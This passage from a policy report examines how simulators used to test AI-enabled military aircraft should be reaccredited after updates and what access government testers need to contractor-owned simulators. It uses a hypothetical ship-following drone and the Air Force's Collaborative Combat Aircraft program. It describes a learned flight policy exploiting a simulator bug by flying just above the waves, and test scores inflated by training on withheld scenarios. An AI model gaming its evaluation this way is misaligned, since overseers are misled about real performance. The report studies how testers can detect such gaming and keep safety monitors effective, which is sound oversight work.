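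The program should also set a maximum intervention rate and measure the actual rate in live flights. If the live rate is well above the rate in simulation, the policy is reaching the limits more often than expected from training, even if the backup has so far recovered the aircraft every time.

The relaxed criteria are justified only while the override works. Hobbs and colleagues write that being able to switch off the F-16's system helped pilots trust it. The system also stays inactive in some conditions, such as when the aircraft is flying too slowly. An F-16 pilot can take over in those cases, but the ship-following aircraft has nobody on board. Its accreditation should therefore state, as a condition of use, that the policy may fly only with the monitor and backup.

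## When does an update to the AI or the simulator require new accreditation?

Under the Army's rules, a simulator needs a new accreditation when someone wants to use it for a different purpose, when its owners release a new reference version, or when the old accreditation is more than three years old. The list probably should also include retraining the AI that the simulator tests, because a retrained AI can make an accredited simulator unreliable even if the simulator has not changed.

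### Five kinds of change

Updates differ in how much of the earlier evidence they leave usable. For the ship-following aircraft, the main cases are these:

| Change | What remains usable | What the program has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector or policy | Measurements of the aircraft, camera and sea, and checks of the simulator's code | Success rates, sensor tolerances, and validation in states that the old version rarely visited |
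| Revised simulator | Live data, unless the developer used them to make the revision | Simulated results and their comparison with live data |
| New sensor or vehicle | Models of weather, terrain and other ships | The camera or dynamics model, most live flights, and the safety monitor's margins |
| New threat or environment | Models of the aircraft, and results for the old conditions | Validation and success rates in the new conditions |
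| New use of old results | All the measurements | The judgment that they are accurate enough |

A simulator revision is often the easiest update to check, because the program can rerun its simulated flights overnight and compare them with live data it already has. But correcting one error can make the results worse if another error was offsetting it. For example, if too little contrast and too little noise have been canceling each other, a developer who corrects only the noise will make the detector look worse than it is.

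New hardware can include the flight computer. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model for another platform. Rounding the detector's parameters to fit a smaller chip can change its detections and their timing, even without retraining.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb as an example of a new use. Its designers intended it for static targets such as buildings, but operators later developed techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it.

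People also find new uses for test results. Suppose the ship-following aircraft had a 90 percent success rate in the simulator, and the test agency accepted an error of 5 percentage points for the fielding decision. A commander later uses the same figure to decide whether two aircraft are enough to keep a ship in view. If the aircraft fail independently, the chance that both lose the ship is 1 percent at a 90 percent success rate and 2.25 percent if the true rate is 85 percent. An error that was acceptable for the fielding decision therefore more than doubles the risk of losing the ship. The failures would probably not be independent, since both aircraft carry the same policy.

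### Why retraining can undermine an accreditation

Validation shows that a simulator is accurate in particular states, and retraining changes which states the policy visits. In an earlier example, the simulator's overall error was at most about 5 percentage points because the policy left the validated states in only 2 percent of missions. Suppose a retrained policy leaves them in 8 percent, perhaps because it has learned to fly lower for a better view. The error could then be as large as about 11 points, so the existing validation no longer shows that the simulator meets a 5-point criterion.

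A retrained detector can cause the same problem even if the aircraft goes nowhere new, because it may be more sensitive to blur or noise that the simulated camera gets slightly wrong. In both cases, the new version could score the same as the old one in simulation but perform much worse at sea.

In a few hours, testers can run the old and updated policies through the same simulated missions and check whether the updated one reaches new states. If it clearly does, that is a good reason to repeat the validation. Finding no new states is a weaker reason to skip it, because the real aircraft may reach states that the simulated one doesn't.

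Systems that keep learning in service are harder still. The autonomy guidebook warns that test results for such a system describe it only at the time of the test, and that the system may eventually lose nearly all its original training. If the ship-following aircraft retrained itself after every mission, the 30 live flights would test 30 different policies. The program could avoid this by freezing the policy in service and treating each new upload as an update.

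### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61 requires verification and validation of modified simulators throughout their life cycles. The accreditation record must identify the version of the simulator and its data, but the instruction doesn't require it to identify the version of the system under test. Whether a retrained policy needs new accreditation therefore depends on the wording of the program's intended-use statement. If the statement names one version of the flight software, a retrained policy is a new use, but if it names only "the aircraft", the old accreditation appears to still apply. Naming the software version is safer, though it means more paperwork.

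The Department of Defense requires a new accreditation for a new use, but lets the team concentrate on what has changed. Its Manual 5000.102 also requires someone to check that any earlier validation applies to the new use.

The Army once let programs share some of this work through class accreditation. Under the Department of the Army's *Management of Army Models and Simulations* (1997), an official could accredit a simulator for a whole class of applications, such as training, but each specific use still needed its own accreditation. The class accreditation was due for renewal when someone proposed a new type of application, when a new reference version appeared, or after three years of active use.

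The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook, signed in May 2025, describes class accreditation and a similar Air Force arrangement for models that many organizations use. But the accreditation chapter of the Department of the Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, doesn't mention class accreditation. It applies the three triggers to every previously accredited simulator. An Army program should therefore check whether class accreditation is still available before planning around it.

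The Army defines a simulator's reference version as the latest one its user group has released to the community. This suits a simulator that many offices share, but a contractor's private simulator may change every day and have no user group, so it isn't clear which of its versions would count. The Army does require a formal procedure for any change to a simulator's baseline, including changes to the programs that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. For the ship-following aircraft, that would cover changes to the script that decides whether a simulated flight succeeded.

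The Army also requires programs to keep updating their digital models and simulations with all relevant real-world data. Each improved reference version makes the simulator subject to reaccreditation, so following the update rule diligently will create more accreditation work.

Manual 5000.101 comes closest to dealing with retrained models. The program manager must define criteria that will trigger further operational testing after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the system's design or environment, and list the measures that testers must repeat as sensors, data feeds and threats change. As the developer trains new models, the test plan must identify the regression tests and validation they need, and use version records to trace changes in the inputs and outputs.

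But the manual lets the program choose the triggers, and the program could decide that only a 10-point drop in recall justifies a new test. The triggers also concern tests of the system, not accreditation of the simulator. And because the manual excludes reinforcement learning, they don't formally apply to the flight policy.

### Proposals for faster renewal

Change-impact analysis identifies which evidence an update affects, so that the program repeats only the necessary tests. The program can organize this analysis with an assurance case, which the autonomy guidebook recommends for systems whose missions evolve. An assurance case breaks a broad claim, such as "the simulator is accurate enough for this decision", into smaller claims until concrete evidence can support each one. If every piece of evidence is labeled with the versions and conditions it depends on, the team can quickly find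 the claims an update leaves unsupported.

The guidebook also recommends code isolation, which means separating safety-critical or mission-critical software from the rest so that testers can examine changes to noncritical software much more lightly. This works for conventional code, but a neural network has no comparable internal boundaries, because retraining may adjust all its parameters at once. A new detector also changes the policy's input, even if the two are in separate software modules. A program should therefore treat retraining either the detector or the policy as a critical change.

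Another proposal is to agree on a range of permitted changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and keeps the device within its intended use. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

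A similar plan for the ship-following program might include these terms:

- The developer may retrain the detector or policy on new data, but may not change the network design, reward formula, camera or intended use.
- The new version may not score more than 2 points lower in any group of withheld scenarios, such as rough seas at night.
- It may leave the validated states in no more than 2 percent of simulated missions.
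- If the new version fails any test, the old one stays in service.

An FDA-style plan would suit the detector better than the policy. A recorded set of images can test much of what X-ray-reading software does, because its output doesn't affect which X-ray comes next. A flight policy's actions partly determine its later inputs, so the plan would also need simulated missions and some live flights.

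Under the defense rules, each accreditation covers one version of the simulator, so an agency can't easily accredit a version that doesn't exist yet. It could instead approve the plan in advance and then sign a short supplement for each new version. The agency would still make the decision but wouldn't need a full set of new documents.

The fastest check is a set of automated regression scenarios, which are fixed missions that the developer reruns after every change with the same weather, ship movements and random numbers. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same mission, any difference in the results should come from the update. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to automate regression and performance tests as far as possible.

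Small live bridging tests can check whether older live evidence still applies. The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook includes sequential analysis, which lets testers examine the result after each flight and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a success rate of 90 percent from one of 75 percent, with about a 10 percent chance of error in either direction. The testers keep a running total:

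after a success, add ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.18

after a failure, add ln(0.25/0.10) = +0.92

They accept the update if the total reaches −2.2, which is −ln(0.9/0.1), and reject it if the total reaches +2.2. Thirteen successes in a row are enough to pass. Each failure raises the number of successes needed by about five, and three failures in the first six flights end the test with the update rejected.

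On average, the test takes about 25 flights if the true success rate is either 90 or 75 percent, compared with 40 for a fixed-length test. That would still use most of the program's 30 flights. For a smaller update, the team could fly three missions in the states that the new policy visits more often, which would give 3,600 second-by-second comparisons with the simulator. These could reveal a simulator error in those states, but they wouldn't provide a new success rate.

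### Three updates to the ship-following aircraft

Suppose the developer fixes a bug that put the wrong time on the position reports sent to operators. Neither the detector nor the policy uses those reports. The team can feed recorded camera frames and instrument readings into the old and new software and compare every steering and throttle command. If the commands and their timing match, the earlier evidence on the aircraft's flying still applies, and the program can record the new version and skip the live flights. If any commands differ, the fix has changed the aircraft's behavior and needs a proper test.

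A retrained detector needs more work. Suppose testers run both versions on 4,000 withheld real frames, each showing a different scene with a ship in it. The new detector finds 100 ships that the old one missed and misses 60 that the old one found. Recall rises by 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.6. But most of the losses are in the 400 frames of rough seas:

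| Frames | Ships gained | Ships lost | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in rough seas | 10 | 50 | −10 points |
| 3,600 in other conditions | 90 | 10 | +2.2 points |
| All 4,000 | 100 | 60 | +1 point |

Under the plan, this version would fail despite its better average. If the developer's next version passed, testers would still have to remeasure its sensitivity to blur, noise and contrast and recalculate the simulator's error budget. They would also have to rerun the simulated missions, because the policy would receive different detections. A few live flights in rough seas at night would be a sensible final check.

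Now suppose the Navy wants to use the aircraft in a warm, shallow gulf full of fishing boats. At night, the water may be almost as warm as a ship's hull, leaving very little contrast in the infrared image. Manual 5000.102 requires separate verification and validation for this new region of the operational envelope, so a pre-agreed plan should not cover the update, even if the software stays the same.

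The program can still reuse its checks of the simulator's code and much of the aircraft's dynamics model, though hot air reduces lift and engine power. It needs real infrared frames from the gulf, recordings of local boat traffic, and enough live flights to estimate a success rate there.

### How test data wear out

A withheld scenario stops being an independent test once its result influences the next version. Suppose the policy fails 100 of 500 withheld scenarios, and testers send the developer a list of the failures. The developer trains on those scenarios until the policy passes 60 of them. The score on the withheld set rises from 80 to 92 percent, but the success rate on new scenarios might rise only to 82 percent.

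Keeping the list secret slows the wear but doesn't stop it, because even a simple pass or fail can influence what the developer does next. For one fixed version and n scenarios chosen at random, the probability that the score exceeds the true success rate by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Each pass or fail can send the developer down one of two paths, so k answers allow for fewer than 2ᵏ different versions. To keep the total probability of such an overestimate below δ, it is enough to have

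n ≥ (k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2t²)

With t at 5 percentage points and δ at 5 percent, a single answer requires about 740 scenarios, 20 answers require 3,400, and a year of weekly answers requires 7,800. These are worst-case figures, and real scenarios can probably be reused more often than they imply. Still, a test set large enough for one decision may be far too small for a year of updates.

Replacing simulated scenarios is quick, since the program can fly thousands of them overnight, but new scenarios from the same simulator will still contain its errors. Manual 5000.101 lists expanding the independent test dataset over time as an optional part of testing. Testers who do this should score the new examples separately. If they add 100 new scenarios to 500 reused ones, and the policy passes 82 percent of the new and 92 percent of the reused, the combined score of about 90 percent hides the weaker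 performance on new scenarios.

Live data cost much more to replace. Suppose the developer revises the simulator ten times, compares each revision with the same 18 validation flights, and keeps the closest match. Those flights have helped to fit the simulator, so the program can no longer use them to validate it. At a hypothetical $25,000 per flight, replacing them would cost $450,000. The program could have fewer flights to replace if it compared revisions with only some of them and held back the rest until it had chosen one, although a smaller held-back set would reveal only larger errors.

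### Speed and independent retesting

Manual 5000.101 requires operational testing to keep pace with the AI model's development, which can be very fast. Teams working on DARPA's X-62A changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, though that was an experiment with a safety pilot. Simulators may also change quickly. The Army's 2025 regulation makes a staff office responsible for processes that enable "continuous integration and continuous delivery" of models and simulations, which means releasing software in small, frequent updates.

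Live testing can't keep up with weekly releases. If a test range can fit in three flights a week, it can complete about six 25-flight tests a year, enough to cover only about one release in eight.

The case for fielding an update quickly is strongest when an enemy is adapting. Suppose an enemy's new tactics cut the aircraft's success rate from 85 to 60 percent. The developer has an update that should restore the rate to 85 percent, but it has a 20 percent chance of being flawed and lowering the rate to 30. The enemy will probably adapt again in 12 weeks, and a full retest takes eight weeks. Fielding the update at once gives an expected success rate of 74 percent over the 12 weeks. Testing first gives 67 percent, even if the test catches every flawed update. With the other figures unchanged, testing first is better only if the chance of a flawed update is above 36 percent.

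This calculation counts only mission success. Losing track of a ship may do little harm, but if the aircraft were armed, a single attack on the wrong vessel could outweigh many successful missions. A working altitude monitor would reduce the risk of a crash but not of a wrong attack. The calculation also assumes that the rate of flawed updates is known, but the program can learn it only by testing some updates thoroughly.

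Independent testers are also needed because a developer under pressure to release an update has an incentive to classify it as minor. Testers could counter this by keeping control of the withheld scenarios and choosing about one release in eight at random for a full live test, whether or not the developer calls it minor. For low-risk updates, that test could happen after fielding. If the new version failed, the program could go back to the previous one, a capability that Manual 5000.101 requires test organizations to support.

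## What access does the government need to contractor-owned simulators?

To check whether a learned policy exploits a contractor's simulator, testers need to run scenarios of their own choice, read detailed logs and change parts of the simulator. They often don't need the source code, which a contractor has the most reason to protect. They also need a copy of the policy that runs outside the contractor's simulator, so they can test it in another one. Whether they get any of this depends mostly on the contract, because the government has few rights by law to a simulator developed with the contractor's own money.

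### What each level of access lets testers check

Suppose the developer of the ship-following aircraft owns the simulator that leaves out the glare below 5 meters, and the aircraft's policy has learned to fly just above the waves. The table lists six levels of access that testers could have, each including those above it.

| Level of access | What testers get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
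| Reports only | The contractor's verification and validation results | Whether the methods were sound and the documents are complete |
| Supervised runs | Contractor staff run missions while testers watch | Whether the reported results are repeatable |
| Free choice of scenarios | Control of the weather, ship movements and number of runs | The success rate in that simulator, including on withheld scenarios |
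| Logs and parameters | Every state, command and camera frame, the simulator's settings, and the ability to start from a chosen state | Where the policy flies, and how the simulator's predictions compare with live flights |
| Right to modify | Permission to switch off or replace parts of the simulator | How much of the score depends on a suspected artifact |
| Source code | The equations and program text | Why an error occurs, and whether there are others |

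Supervised runs would repeatedly show the aircraft keeping the ship in view. One copy of the simulator running in real time completes only 24 flights in an eight-hour day, so testers could easily miss a rare flaw. With free choice of scenarios and enough computers, they could run thousands of flights. They would control the wind and waves, but the policy would still choose its height, so the success rate would stay high and would not reveal the missing glare.

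Testers would see from the logs that the policy spends much of its time near the water. They could then render the same patch of sea from 6 meters and from 4 meters, and the sudden change would reveal the bug. To measure how much the policy relies on the bug, they would have to add the glare and run the missions again, which requires the right to modify the simulator. Contractor staff could instead make the change under supervision, which would protect the code, but testers would have to trust them to make it correctly.

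Source code would help engineers repair the bug, and they might find other errors before a policy exploits them. It is less useful for an initial search for errors, because a large simulator may contain far more code than a test team can read. If a neural renderer produces the images, there may be no line of code for glare.

Testers also need some of the training history. In an earlier example, choosing the best of 50 equally good policies inflated the winner's expected score by 11 percentage points. Choosing the best of five would inflate it by about 6. Testers can't tell how many policies were compared from a report that gives only the winner's score.

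### What the law gives the government

The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) describes data license rights as licenses to use, modify, reproduce, release or disclose a contractor's intellectual property. But a program could pay for an entire simulator, hold the broadest possible rights in it, and still have no copy if the contract didn't require delivery.

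The department's contracting rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), set the standard rights in delivered software mainly according to who paid to develop it:

| Rights | Usual case | What the government may do with its copy |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for everything | Use it, modify it and give it to anyone for any purpose |
| Government-purpose | Both sides paid | Use and modify it, and share it with other contractors for government work, including competitions. These rights normally become unlimited after five years |
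| Restricted | The contractor paid for everything | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it, but share it only in narrow circumstances |
| Commercial license | The contractor sells it commercially | Whatever the standard license allows, unless the two sides negotiate more |

The restricted category would seriously hinder simulation, because one copy would take 69 days to run the 5,000 evaluation flights that 100 copies could finish in 17 hours. The right to modify may also be of little use if the contractor delivers compiled code without the source.

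Under the DFARS, development counts as privately funded even if the contractor charged it to overhead, part of which the government may reimburse through the prices of other contracts. The rules apply this funding test to the smallest practicable part of the software, so the government can have different rights to different parts of one simulator. If the government paid for the infrared camera model, both sides paid for the sea model, and the contractor paid for the core that connects them, a competitor could receive the two models but generally not the core.

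Programs can also negotiate special licenses, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025). Even when the contractor paid for development, the law gives the government unlimited rights in data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except detailed manufacturing or process data. This provision probably doesn't help the government get access to a simulator, because it covers technical data, which the DFARS distinguishes from computer software, and "training" there means teaching people to use equipment.

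Recent defense authorization acts haven't closed this gap. In their report on the fiscal 2024 act, House and Senate conferees asked GAO to consider how data rights affect logistics. Congress debated broader "right to repair" provisions for the fiscal 2026 act but left them out of the final law. Those provisions concerned maintenance, so they might not have given testers access to simulators.

The department also has a long record of not obtaining rights it could negotiate. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2021) found that the department often doesn't acquire the intellectual property it needs to operate and maintain weapon systems. MeriTalk reports that in 2025 the inspector general found the Air Force was not "effectively and consistently" writing its data needs into contracts.

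### What testers should ask for in the contract

Under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102, the operational test agency must work with the program manager on contracts that provide:

- access to simulators critical to the operational test, their results, and the reports on their verification, validation and accreditation
- data from the contractor's own tests
- access to the contractor's experts on those simulators
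- support for government-led accreditation, such as use of the contractor's laboratories or delivery of its simulators
- help with improving the simulator as new test data arrive

The manual doesn't define access, so a contractor could argue that supervised runs are enough. A program that wanted logs or the right to modify the simulator would have to write them into the contract. The access provisions, like the rest of the manual, may not apply to a simulator that the contractor uses only for training.

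The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled systems, goes further. It directs test organizations to seek access to the developer's computing environment, training data, training methods and models, including trained parameters. The access must be detailed enough to evaluate the developer's performance results. Testers should also seek software that emulates the real system's software or hardware, and the documents that define its interfaces. This would cover most of what testers need for the ship detector. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning, so a contractor could refuse the same terms for the flight policy.

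*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that contracts require developers to share information about design techniques and engineering practices. This information would help testers identify which parts of a system use AI, but it wouldn't by itself let them run the contractor's simulator.

### The contractors' case and the testers' case

A training simulator may be one of an autonomy company's most valuable assets. It can contain years of flight data, sensor measurements and methods that competitors would like to copy. A company that paid for its simulator may hope to recover the cost over several programs, which is harder if the government can give the simulator to a rival. Contractors can also object on security grounds, because an accurate model of an aircraft's sensors shows when those sensors fail, and each extra copy has to be protected.

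Government officials accept part of this argument. They told GAO that asking for more data rights than a program needs can raise its costs or lead contractors not to bid. Programs also may not be able to use everything they receive. The five programs GAO selected received thousands of data items and struggled to check them for completeness and accuracy. An office would gain little from a simulator's entire source code if it had no one to read it.

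Above all, testers want to be independent of the contractor. If contractor staff choose the scenarios and process the results, the company with the most to gain from a good score controls the evidence. The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulation in its autonomy guidebook to separate evaluations from "developer goals". Testers also want to be able to reuse a simulator for the next aircraft or for another company's policy.

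Without that freedom, a program can become dependent on one supplier. All five programs in GAO's study had gaps in their data rights that contributed to this dependence, which officials said can raise costs and lengthen repairs. GAO chose programs with known problems and studied maintenance, so its findings don't show how common dependence on a simulator is. But simulators could create dependence in a similar way. If the only accredited simulator belongs to the current supplier, a competitor's policy has to wait for a new simulator and new validation flights. Manual 5000.102 offers some protection by requiring a test database that the program owns, so the live data should at least remain available.

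Testers can check whether a system exploits simulator artifacts while the contractor keeps the source code and the right to sell the simulator elsewhere, so the government's and the contractor's interests conflict less than they seem to.

### Four ways to arrange access

A government-owned reference simulator gives testers the most control, but building one is expensive and may not remove the need for the contractor's help. Lockheed Martin was to provide the simulator for the F-35 fighter's operational test, but in 2015 the program switched to a government-run one, the Joint Simulation Environment. The program still needed Lockheed's software model of the aircraft, and testers didn't finish the runs for record until September 2023.

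It is also unclear who should be allowed to use a reference simulator. CNAS recommends giving contractors and testers common, validated simulation tools, perhaps with shared models of the environment and enemy threats. This would avoid a lot of duplicate work, but the department would have to keep a separate evaluation simulator that contractors couldn't use for training.

Hosted access leaves the simulator with the contractor and lets testers use it remotely. It can provide everything up to the right to modify, without the contractor delivering a copy. But if the simulator runs on the contractor's servers, the contractor may be able to see the withheld scenarios and train on them. Running it on government-controlled servers would prevent this, as long as the contractor can't read the logs.

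In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party holds the source code and releases it if, for instance, the company goes bankrupt or stops supporting the simulator. This is useful insurance for an aircraft that may serve for 20 years, but it doesn't help with routine testing, because testers can't see the code until it is released. Someone also has to check that the stored code matches the accredited version and still compiles.

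A common interface lets the contractor's compiled policy run in a government simulator, so neither side has to reveal its source code. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends open architectures with government-owned interfaces and built-in connections for test instruments, and notes that federal law requires a modular open approach. Under the law, the government also normally gets government-purpose rights in technical data about such an interface. This applies even if the contractor paid to develop the interface, but the department must then negotiate compensation.

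The interface has to carry the same kind of data the real aircraft would receive. If the government simulator sends the ship's exact position instead of infrared frames, it doesn't test the detector. A policy might also do badly because of a faulty connection, so the contractor should be able to check the connection on practice scenarios before the real test.

The ship-following program could combine several of these arrangements in one contract:

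- The contractor delivers a compiled copy of each candidate policy and detector, with full interface documents.
- Testers can run any number of copies of a fixed simulator version on government-controlled servers, and can save complete logs.
- Testers may replace the camera, sea and dynamics models, or have the contractor do so within a week.
- The contractor reports the reward formula, the randomization ranges and the number of policies it trained before choosing one.
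- The source code goes into escrow.

The program should ask bidders to price these terms before it chooses a winner, because afterward it would be negotiating with the only company that could provide them.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, shows how much a common interface can do. General Atomics and Anduril won contracts in April 2024 to develop the first two types, and both types began flight testing in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

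The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that flies their missions. The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard. A consortium developed it as a baseline architecture, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that Collins Aerospace was integrating A-GRA on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI was integrating it on Anduril's. DefenseScoop describes the work as a retrofit of both prototypes.

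The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes one software supplier on each aircraft, which shows that the architecture works with different products. A program official says this proves that the service is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor", but the evidence is weaker than that claim. Flying both companies' software on the same aircraft would better test whether a supplier can be replaced.

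The program moved into production in June 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service plans to buy over 150 of the aircraft by the end of the decade. The service put six software companies in a pool and funded Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month competitive phases. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but for six years it can order licenses from any company in the pool. All six companies must continuously comply with A-GRA.

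The aircraft program has continued to grow. By September, the Air Force wanted at least 500 CCA by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). On December 2, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the General Atomics aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile in a test.

Much less is public about the simulators. The two Air Force announcements give no information about who owns them, how accurate they are, what access testers have or how much of the software is learned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programs but does not assess CCA separately. It found that most programs use or plan to use modular open systems, while few test a complete digital prototype in a digital version of the operational environment. Open interfaces therefore seem to be spreading faster than the simulators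 that could use them.

A-GRA could make independent simulation much easier. If a government simulator used the same interface as the aircraft, testers could run all six companies' software in it without seeing their source code. This would matter for the competition because results from each company's own simulator aren't comparable. For example, one company's software might succeed in 85 percent of real missions and 87 percent of missions in its own simulator, while a rival's succeeds in 80 percent and 91 percent. If the Air Force relied on the simulator scores, it would pick the worse product. A shared simulator would remove that problem, though its errors could still favor a company that had trained its software in a similar simulator.

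The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs, and the payment depends partly on operator feedback and combat performance. These terms give the Air Force some financial protection against optimistic results and give companies a reason to care about real performance, but combat evidence comes too late to inform the decision whether to field the software.

A General Atomics aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026, and flights resumed in May with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Testers with access to the simulator and its logs could replay that takeoff with both the old and the corrected software. If the old version didn't crash in simulation, they would have found a flaw in the simulator.
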